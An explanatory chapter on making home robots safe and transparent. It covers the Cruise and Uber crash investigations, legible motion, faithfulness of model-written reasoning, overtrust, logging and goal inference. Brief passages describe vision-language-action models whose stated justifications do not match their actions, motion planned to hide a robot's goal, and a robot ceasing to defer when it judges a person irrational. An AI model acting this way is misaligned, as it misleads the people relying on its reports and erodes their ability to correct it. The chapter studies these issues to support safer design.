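The most thoroughly documented failure of self-monitoring involves a car. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its scattered timelines into one. The main events were these:

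| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders braking, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
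| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels registers a fault and orders a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. It has dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own calculation, braking the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided the impact. But they agree about what followed, and Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

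The self-check that failed was the collision detector. It correctly registered an impact but misjudged which part of the car had been hit, which it inferred from the objects the car had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the detector classified the collision as a side impact. The software therefore ordered the car to pull over to the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact.

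The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this order should not have moved it. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software determined that the car still had some way to go. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. A check on the condition of the car's body would therefore have correctly passed it. The software made no allowance for being wrong about the collision. With KnowNo's approach, it might have kept both a front and a side collision as possibilities, in which case the safe response is to stay put. It could have reached the same decision without statistics, since a pedestrian who disappears from tracking just before an impact may well be under the car.

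The check that finally stopped the car was much cruder. It detected that the left rear wheel was no longer rotating in step with the others, because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. It couldn't identify the cause, but it showed that the car wasn't moving as it should. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the check took about four seconds from the moment the car moved off.

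A person could have prevented the dragging if the car had waited. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had paused for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. A ten-second wait would have added little to the risk of another crash, which grows over the minutes a car stands in a traffic lane at night. That risk is still a reason to pull over, and Cruise had also drawn criticism for cars that blocked the streets.

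These findings come from an investigation that Cruise paid for and partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favorably as possible. The account of the failed check is still credible because it reflects poorly on the company.

The tea robot needs a similar rule for contact it can't explain. If its wheels or arm meet unexpected resistance, it should stop, keep the mug level and call someone, even if it concludes that it has only bumped into a chair. If it may be pressing on somebody, it should also let the arm go slack, which relieves the pressure without driving the arm anywhere new.

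## Making a robot show what it is doing and what it cannot do

When the tea robot stops because of contact it can't explain, the mother sees only a machine standing still with a mug. It may be waiting for her to move her foot, it may have broken down, or it may be about to start moving again. To know what to do, she needs the robot to show her its goal, its next move, how sure it is, and whether anything is wrong with it.

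Engineers have several channels for this, and each leaves something out:

| Channel | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Goal and next move | Works only while somebody is watching |
| Lights and sounds | Warning that the robot is about to move or has a fault | Small vocabulary, which people have to learn |
| Speech and text | Reasons, questions, confidence | Slow, and possibly false |
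| Logs | Reconstructing an accident | No help at the time |

Speech can be too slow to let people know what a robot is about to do. Saying "I'm going to pick up the mug nearest to you" takes about three seconds, and an arm can cross the table in two. People also watch the arm and draw conclusions from its movement, whether or not its designers intended that.

### Predictable and legible movement

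*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In handwriting, for example, our friends would expect our usual scrawl in our diary, but we write more carefully when somebody else has to read what we wrote.

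The mathematics appears in full in a later article by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. It assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let C be the cost of a stretch of movement, for example its length. The hand started at S and is now at Q, and V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest way from Q to a possible goal G. The observer's belief in G is then

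P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. The fraction compares the route through Q with the best route from the start, so a detour that makes no sense for a goal counts against that goal. The legibility of a whole path is the average belief in the true goal G*, weighted towards the beginning:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

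T is the duration of the movement. The weight f(t) falls to zero at the end, when the goal is obvious anyway.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the tea robot's gripper, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right one, and at first the mother thinks both equally likely. Let the cost be 0.2 per centimetre, which makes a path about 2.7 times less likely for every 5 cm of detour. Because both cups are equally far from the start, most of the terms cancel:

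P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (d_left − d_right)))

Here d_left and d_right are the remaining distances to each cup. A predictable reach is a straight line. In a more legible reach, the gripper first heads for a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm ahead, then turns in towards the cup. This path is only 4.4 cm longer.

| Share of the time elapsed | Belief in the right cup, straight path | Belief in the right cup, bent path |
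|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 71% | 88% |
| 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Legibility score | 0.64 | 0.74 |

If each reach takes two seconds, the mother is 80% sure after about 1.3 seconds with the straight path and 0.75 seconds with the bent one. If the right cup is the hot one and her hand is beside it, the extra half second may give her time to pull her hand back.

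The formula also gives high scores to absurd movements. If the gripper swung out 40 cm to the right, the calculated belief would be 97%, but a real person might conclude that the robot was reaching for neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be, so that the robot exaggerates only as far as the model of the observer remains plausible.

An online experiment tested the idea on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations, and they scored the predictable paths 0.8 points higher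 on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation between answers.

HERB's supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each gave a different answer. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object for support. Observers who expect something other than efficiency will interpret the movement differently, so a builder should ask a few future users what they expect before choosing C.

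A further experiment supported the cap on exaggeration. In 297 usable responses to seven paths, legibility improved with moderate exaggeration but not beyond that. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path, and those shown the most exaggerated one were much more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

The observer's position matters too. If the mother sits at the end of the table and looks along the line between the cups, she will hardly notice a sideways bend. The robot should then calculate the distances as they appear from her chair, or show which cup it has chosen in another way she can see, such as turning its head towards it.

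*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that movements that reveal a robot's goal also improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked with a robot on a physical task. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which path reveals its goal can also find one that hides it.

Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's large robot models can move legibly, because developers mostly train them to complete tasks. One option is to have the model propose several movements, discard the unsafe ones and carry out the most legible of the rest. This requires a list of possible goals, which is easy to make when the robot is reaching for one of two cups but hard in a cluttered kitchen.

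### Showing what it is unable to do

A robot that tries to lift a jug that is too heavy may stop moving, which looks the same as a software crash. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the robot act out the attempt instead. The gripper stays on the jug while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the movement the gripper would have made. For example, the robot raises its elbow when it can't lift a jug and leans its body towards a shelf it can't push.

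To choose the movement, the program compares the displacement u of each body part with the displacement w that the gripper should have made:

similarity = |u| × |w| × (cos θ)^k

θ is the angle between the two, and a larger k makes direction matter more than size. Suppose the elbow can move 10 cm at 30 degrees from vertical or 8 cm straight up. With k = 1, the first option wins by 8.7 to 8 (leaving out |w|, which is the same for both). With k = 3, the value in the main study, the second wins by 8 to 6.5, and the robot clearly lifts.

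In that study, 120 people watched videos of five impossible tasks, including opening a locked cabinet and pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the new movements, and half saw a robot repeat its failed action, which was then the standard automatic method. With the new movements, 95% picked the right goal, compared with 60% with the repeated action. The reason for the failure was harder to convey. When participants ranked five possible reasons, the correct one had an average rank of 1.98 with the new movements, compared with 3.02 with the repeated action, so many people still preferred another explanation.

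The method covers only tasks in which the gripper can't move something to where it should go. It can't show that a camera is dirty or that the robot doesn't know which mug to bring. Acting out the effort next to a full mug would also be a bad idea. But the motion takes as little as half a second to compute, and it works for people who are hard of hearing. The tea robot could sensibly raise one elbow and say, "This jug is too heavy for me."

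### Whether the stated reason drove the action

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves, and the robot could read it aloud. This would be useful if the text described what the robot was about to do and why, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that it often doesn't.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that had to put soup and butter in a basket. It correctly wrote a plan to pick up the soup, but then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the researchers found the written plans 100% accurate and traced most failures to the part of the model that generates movement.

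One remedy is to generate several candidate movements, simulate the result of each and have a second model choose the one that best fits the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by more on some unfamiliar ones. However, the method has to predict what each movement will do, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined driving models, which write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then output a path. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged five links: whether the description fitted the camera image, whether the description supported the justification, whether the justification supported the manoeuvre, and whether the path fitted each of those last two. On about 20,000 scenes from German roads, the results depended heavily on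 training:

| Training | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human drivers | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Then rewarded for an accurate path | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Then rewarded for an accurate path and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Even the best of these models drove in a way that didn't fit its own justification in 29% of scenes. Its score may also be flattering, because the reward came from a critic trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini then did the marking. (On a sample, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.)

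The team also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but sped up. The model trained for consistency got both its reasoning and its path right in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three for a leading open model. The researchers report this as 1.6 times the rate, but five and three scenes are far too few to establish an improvement. The more informative result is that all the models rarely got both right.

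Consistency also doesn't show that a model's stated reasoning caused its action. A model can compute its path directly from the camera image and separately write an explanation that matches it at every step. To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the path changes. If they replace the written manoeuvre "keep lane" with "turn right" and the car still goes straight on, the text didn't determine its path.

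*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a robot-arm model, from the paper *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. Changing the names of objects in the reasoning affected the arm's movement, but changing the order of the steps or the spatial terms did not. If the tea robot's model behaved the same way, a household could put some trust in the word "mug" in "I'll take the mug on the left before the plates" as a guide to what the robot would do, but very little in "on the left" or "before".

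A builder can avoid much of this problem by having the low-level software, rather than the model, explain faults. When the collision reflex stops the arm, that software has a record of which signal passed which threshold and can report it with a fixed sentence such as "I stopped because something pushed against my left arm." This explanation is faithful because it names the event that triggered the stop. It also leaves out whether the obstacle was a chair or a person, which would be a guess.

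When the only explanation for a choice comes from the model, the builder can test that explanation. Suppose the robot leaves the pill box on the table and says it did so because the box contains medicine. The builder can replace the pill box with a sweet tin of the same size, then repeat the test with pills in an unfamiliar container. If the robot leaves the tin but clears away the unfamiliar container, the medicine had little effect on its original choice.

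### People who believe the robot too readily

A faithful warning is no use if people ignore it, and some experiments suggest that people will follow a robot even when what they can see suggests they shouldn't. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported the best-known experiment in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, taking half of them on a pointless detour through another room first. While the volunteer completed a questionnaire, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot then stood in the corridor and pointed to an exit the volunteer had not used, although the volunteer could have left the way they came in.

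All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it lose its way. With only 13 people in that group, the true share who would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost could still be as high as about 20%. Even so, the researchers had expected a very different result. In their earlier study, set in a virtual building, people had tended to stop following a robot that made mistakes.

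The team then tried more obvious robot failures on a few more volunteers. In one variant, the robot visibly broke down before the emergency and then pointed into a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Of six people, two obeyed, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

This may not all have been trust in the robot. The volunteers knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't endanger them. The robot also carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so they may have thought it had information about the fire that they lacked. But the mother could reason in much the same way, since her daughter bought the robot and presumably checked it.

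Related experiments had broadly similar results. Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) had a home robot make odd requests of visitors, such as to pour orange juice on a plant. Visitors who had seen it malfunction rated it less trustworthy, but complied about as often as the others. Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student residence, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 16 of 21 when it appeared to be delivering food. Compliance therefore depends a good deal on the robot's apparent role, which a designer controls through its name, uniform and what it carries.

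Salem's result also shows why a questionnaire is a poor test of overtrust. *TICK* (Diab and Demiris, 2025) notes that researchers still measure trust more often with questionnaires than by observing behaviour, such as how close people stand. The robot in that paper estimates a person's trust partly from such behaviour. It hands objects directly to people who seem to trust it and puts them on a table for people who don't. This may suit a packet of coffee, but it would be a mistake with hot tea, because the person who trusts the robot most may be the least prepared for a spill.

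Human-like design can make a robot's limits harder to see. *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* (Schleidgen and Friedrich, 2022) discusses the argument that a human-like robot encourages an illusion of understanding, in which people project their own attitudes onto the machine. The paper offers philosophical analysis and no experiment of its own, but it gives builders a reason to be careful with nods and eye contact. If a robot nods whenever somebody speaks, the speaker will reasonably think that it has understood.

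### Saying how sure it is

One remedy for overtrust is for the robot to show its confidence. In an experiment by Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013), people shared control of a mobile robot whose reliability sometimes dropped. Seeing the robot's confidence affected when they took over the driving, independently of how much they said they trusted it.

Much of the more recent evidence comes from text systems. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI system. When the system began uncertain answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

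Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) found that when an AI system's stated confidence did not match its accuracy, people relied on the system at the wrong times and had difficulty noticing the problem. Telling them about the mismatch made them more suspicious but did not improve their decisions, because they then relied on the system too little.

These participants sat at a screen and had time to think, but the mother may have a second or two to decide whether to take a mug. For her, a percentage is probably less useful than a change in what the robot does. If its grip is uncertain, it can put the mug down and say, "I might drop this." The daughter has more time and can use a record of results, such as two spills in the last hundred deliveries.

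### How much to say and when to interrupt

If the robot does 20 jobs a day and announces five steps in each, it speaks 100 times a day, and the household will soon stop listening. The robot should therefore show routine information through its movement and perhaps a light, and keep speech for questions, faults and warnings. It should also answer when somebody asks what it is doing.

A robot can use a simple calculation to decide when to ask a question. Suppose an interruption takes half a minute of the mother's time, and bringing the wrong plate wastes two minutes. Interrupting her is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5 / 2, or 25%. If the family would give up 5,000 minutes to avoid a second dose of pills, the threshold for medicines is one in 10,000, so in practice the robot would always ask. These figures are invented, but the family can set the ratio between them without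 knowing anything about robotics.

The robot also has to time what it says. A question asked while the mother is getting out of her chair could make her lose her balance, so ordinary questions should wait until she is settled. A warning can't wait, and it has to come before the movement it concerns. If she needs two seconds to understand "I'm coming past on your left" and another two to draw in her feet, the robot has to speak at least four seconds before it reaches her.

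### What to record for investigators

After an accident, investigators need more than the robot's own explanation of what it did. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, the engineering body IEEE's 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

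The lower levels require documents and training material for users. Level 3 adds a way for users to ask why the robot just did something, and level 4 adds a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard defines transparent information as honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. So a robot that answers the level 3 question by reading out its model's written reasoning may not meet this definition unless its makers have shown that the reasoning influences what it does.

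Someone investigating a tea spill would want the sensor data, the instruction, the software version, the policy's commands, any changes a safety filter made to those commands, and whatever the robot displayed or said. These records need timestamps from the same clock, because finding the cause can depend on knowing the order of events within a second. The log should also include the model's written reasoning, labelled as model output rather than as the cause of the action.

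Storage is manageable. Two arms with seven joints each produce about 0.22 MB of data per second if the robot records four readings per joint a thousand times a second. Three cameras at 0.5 MB per second each bring the total to 1.7 MB per second. That is nearly 150 GB a day, but ten minutes of data takes up only about 1 GB. The robot can keep just the last ten minutes, overwriting older data, and save them permanently only after an incident.

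This also limits how much the robot intrudes on a family's privacy. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. A robot that stored every day's video would create many more such risks. The family should know who can open the saved recordings.

The designer still has to decide what counts as an incident. The Cruise car detected its collision but misclassified it, so the recorder should save its data after any unexpected contact, however the software classifies it. It should also keep recording afterwards, because the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian in the nine seconds after the impact. American rules for the recorders in ordinary cars long concentrated instead on the five seconds before a crash. The mother also needs a button that saves the recording, since the robot may not detect that it has hurt somebody.

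## Working out what people intend

A robot can announce every movement in good time and still do the wrong thing because it has misread the people around it. Suppose the next day the daughter leaves the house again and says only, "Clear the table," while her mother is sitting there with half a bowl of soup. A robot that follows the instruction literally will take the soup away before her mother has finished eating.

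To avoid this, the robot has to answer questions at several levels:

- Where will the mother move next? She may be about to push her chair back into the robot's path.
- What goal is she pursuing? She may want to finish her soup, or she may have had enough.
- What does the instruction mean? "The table" may or may not include her bowl.
- What does she believe, and what would she want if the robot asked? She may assume that the robot can see she is still eating, and so not think of telling it.

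The robot has to predict movement many times a second, but it may need a conversation to find out what someone believes. A mistake about movement can injure a person immediately. Mistakes about beliefs usually lead only to unwanted help, but they can do just as much harm when medicines are involved.

### Inferring a goal from actions

The standard method is Bayesian goal inference. The robot starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each goal G before it observes anything. It then considers how likely the person's action a would be under each goal:

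P(G | a) = P(a | G) × P(G) / Σ P(a | G′) × P(G′)

The sum runs over all the goals on the robot's list. To calculate P(a | G), the robot needs a model of how people choose. Nobody always picks the best action, so researchers usually model people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

P(a | G) = exp(β × Q(a, G)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, G))

Q(a, G) scores how well the action serves the goal, and the sum runs over the actions the person could have taken. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses this model and describes it as well established in psychology and econometrics. The model also resembles the formula for legible movement, in which the mother inferred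 the robot's goal from the path of its gripper.

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that the mother is still eating and that she has finished. The daughter's instruction suggests that lunch is over, so it starts with 30% for "still eating". With invented scores and β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| What she does with the bowl | Score if still eating | Score if finished | Probability if still eating | Probability if finished |
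|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls it closer | 2 | 0 | 67% | 9% |
| Leaves it where it is | 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Pushes it away | 0 | 2 | 9% | 67% |

She pulls the bowl closer. The probability that she is still eating becomes

0.3 × 0.67 / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 76%

A second sign of equal strength, such as picking up her spoon, would raise the robot's estimate to 96%. But at 76% the robot can already clear the empty glass and the other plates, which suits her in either case, and leave the bowl for later.

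A robot with a high β expects people to act very rationally, so it infers too much from a single movement. If she pushes the bowl away instead, the robot puts the chance that she is still eating at 5%. With β = 3, it would put the chance at only 0.1%, even though she may have moved the bowl to rest her arm, or her hand may have shaken.

The list of goals can also be incomplete. She may have pulled the bowl closer to look for a hair in it, which the designer never listed as a goal. The formula divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the robot can become nearly certain of a wrong one. Designers can partly fix this by adding "something else" to the list and treating every action as equally likely under it. This option then becomes more probable when her behaviour fits none of the other goals.

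### Where people will walk

When a robot predicts where a person will move, the possible goals are places, such as the door, the stove or the other side of the street. The robot can often predict the next second or two without considering goals. Christoph Schöller and colleagues reported in 2020 that extending a pedestrian's last movement in a straight line predicted paths better than the leading neural networks of the time. Goals become more useful over longer periods, when people turn, stop or wait for a gap in traffic.

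A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when software gets both of these wrong. At 9:58 pm on 18 March, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

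| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
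| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. Without them, it could not project her path in a straight line, so it used the typical goal of the new category instead. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to travel along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would not move.

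The software also assigned no goal to people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that it could still have predicted the pedestrian's path from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

In terms of the formula, the software gave crossing a prior of almost zero and then discarded the evidence. Suppose the prior had been 1%, and that each half-second of sideways movement is five times as likely from someone crossing as from someone travelling along the road. After two seconds, the probability of crossing would be 86%. If the software discards the earlier movement after every half-second, the probability never gets above 5%. If the prior is exactly zero, the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

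People at the company knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block, but nobody had put that knowledge into the software. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to expect them.

According to the NTSB, the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking fully by about two seconds before impact, but at that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and had switched off the automatic braking installed by the carmaker, Volvo.

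The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the faulty prediction, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a video. The NTSB listed the company's poor management of its software's known limits among the contributing factors. Better prediction would probably have saved the victim's life, but an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes might have saved it too.

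Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When the company replayed the sensor data through a newer version, the software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the result can't show how much each correction contributed because the new version contained other changes.

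A builder of home robots should copy both corrections, since a robot could easily mistake a woman behind a walking frame for furniture. Collision prevention is also safer if it doesn't depend on guessing people's goals. The separation formula for industrial robots, for example, assumes that a person may walk straight at the machine at 1.6 m/s. If a robot predicts that the mother is about to stand up, it has good reason to keep further away from her than the formula requires, but a prediction that she will stay seated is a poor reason to come closer.

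This rule causes a problem in crowded places, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010 as the "freezing robot problem". If a robot allows for every person going anywhere, it finds no safe path and stops. A robot in a busy hospital corridor therefore has to rely partly on prediction. It can limit the damage from a wrong guess by moving slowly and keeping its force within the limits for contact.

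### When only the person knows the goal

So far, the robot has watched the mother as though she were unaware of it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what a person values from their behaviour, usually makes the same assumption. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify two problems with using it for value alignment. The first is that a robot that adopts the values it infers may see people drink coffee in the morning and end up wanting coffee itself. The second is that efficient behaviour often teaches the robot poorly, because someone who makes coffee quickly never shows it where the spare beans are.

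Their alternative is a game for two players, a person and a robot. At each step both of them observe the state of the world s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ stands for what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because she and the robot share the same reward, her teaching and its learning both increase that reward, though nobody has programmed either as a goal.

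In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

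The same structure gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose taking away a finished bowl earns 1 point, taking soup from someone who is still eating loses 10, and leaving the bowl earns 0. After the mother pushes the bowl away, the robot estimates a 5% chance that she is still eating. Taking the bowl at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points. Asking first and doing what she says has an expected value of 0.95, because if she answers honestly, the robot won't take soup she is still eating. The robot therefore asks, as long as interrupting her subtracts less than half a point.

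A robot that is already sure of the person's goal gains little by asking. With β = 3, the robot would estimate a 0.1% chance that she is still eating, and asking would improve its result by only about 0.01. If interrupting her lowers the result by 0.1, the β = 1 robot asks and the β = 3 robot takes the bowl. The two robots have the same goal and saw the same movement. They differ only in β, which is how rational they expect her to be.

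The value of asking also depends on how reliable the robot thinks her answers are. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, asking is still worth about 0.8. If she answers wrongly more than roughly 34% of the time, taking the bowl without asking scores better. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines this problem with a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. The robot has reason to defer because it is uncertain what the person wants, but that reason weakens if it regards her as irrational. A robot whose microphone garbles the mother's speech might wrongly conclude that she answers at random and stop listening to her. A builder should therefore make a plain "no" binding, and not let the robot weigh it against its own estimate of what she wants.

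Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model of the human in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time, and then the robot took over. The researchers varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, and the robot did best when it expected moderate rationality. It learned nothing from watching if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different preferences predicted exactly the same path, so the robot could not use the path to tell them apart.

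Real people depart from the model in other ways. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) warn that people may give wrong safety signals and that several people may hold different values. They also cite evidence that people's feedback depends on what the robot is currently doing. If the robot spilled half the tea yesterday and only a little today, the mother may praise it, and the robot may learn that a little spilling is fine.

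A deeper objection is that the game assumes the person knows what she wants. The mother may not have decided whether to finish her soup, and she may decide only because the robot asks. The researchers also acknowledge that their best solutions require both players to agree on a strategy beforehand, which is not feasible with real people. The game explains why a robot should stay uncertain and ask, but not yet how to build such a robot.

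### People who act in order to be understood

People often change how they act so that a helper can tell what they want. Fisac and colleagues built this into a game between a simulated human and a robot. The human is pedagogic, meaning that she considers what the robot will conclude from her actions. The robot is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets her actions assuming that she does this.

In one cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew which dish she wanted learns nothing from this. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it revises its belief and makes soup.

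With four possible recipes, the team calculated how often each pair would cook the right one:

| How rational the human is | Robot that ignores teaching | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large when people are fairly consistent and small when they are not. However, these figures come from a simulated human, not real participants. The simulated human followed exactly the model that the robot assumed, so the figures show how much the robot could gain if real people behaved that way.

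When people aren't trying to teach it, a pragmatic robot can read messages into accidents. The mother may be waiting because she is tired, not because of the spinach. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan found in 2019 that wrongly assuming that people are teaching is riskier than failing to notice when they are. For a frail user with slow or shaky movements, taking actions at face value and asking more often seems the better default.

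A signal may also have more than one possible meaning. Fisac and colleagues point out that a red button could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue one", provided both sides agree. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but a household may have its own. In one family, pushing a plate to the middle of the table means "I've finished", and in another it means "help yourselves".

### What people wrongly believe about the robot

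Even an honest and careful instruction can mislead a robot if the person giving it is mistaken about what the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, illustrate this with a robot that has to make tea. The quickest way is to use the poor-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wants the good leaves on the top shelf but forgets to say so. She does give the robot a plan to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, but the robot can't climb ladders.

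It could reject the plan as impossible, or follow the bare instruction and use the poor leaves. In the researchers' method, it instead imagines the plan working as she expects and lists everything that would then be true. There would be tea made from good leaves, and the ladder would be standing at the cupboard, used. Let G_H be the goal she stated, G* the goal she really has and S the full list. Then

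G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S

A person's real goal includes everything she said and may include other facts she expected to be true, but nothing beyond those. The robot has to find out which of these other facts she cares about. Asking "Is that all you want?" doesn't work well, because she takes too much for granted. She would never think to mention that tea needs water, but she would object to tea without it. So the robot asks about specific facts, starting with the most informative.

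To estimate which facts matter to her, the robot looks for details that explain why her plan was longer than necessary. She wouldn't need a ladder to reach leaves at the bottom of a cupboard, so fetching one suggests that either the good leaves or the ladder mattered to her. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to a plan instead of a movement. Once the robot knows that she doesn't care about the ladder, it can get the good leaves another way, perhaps with a longer arm.

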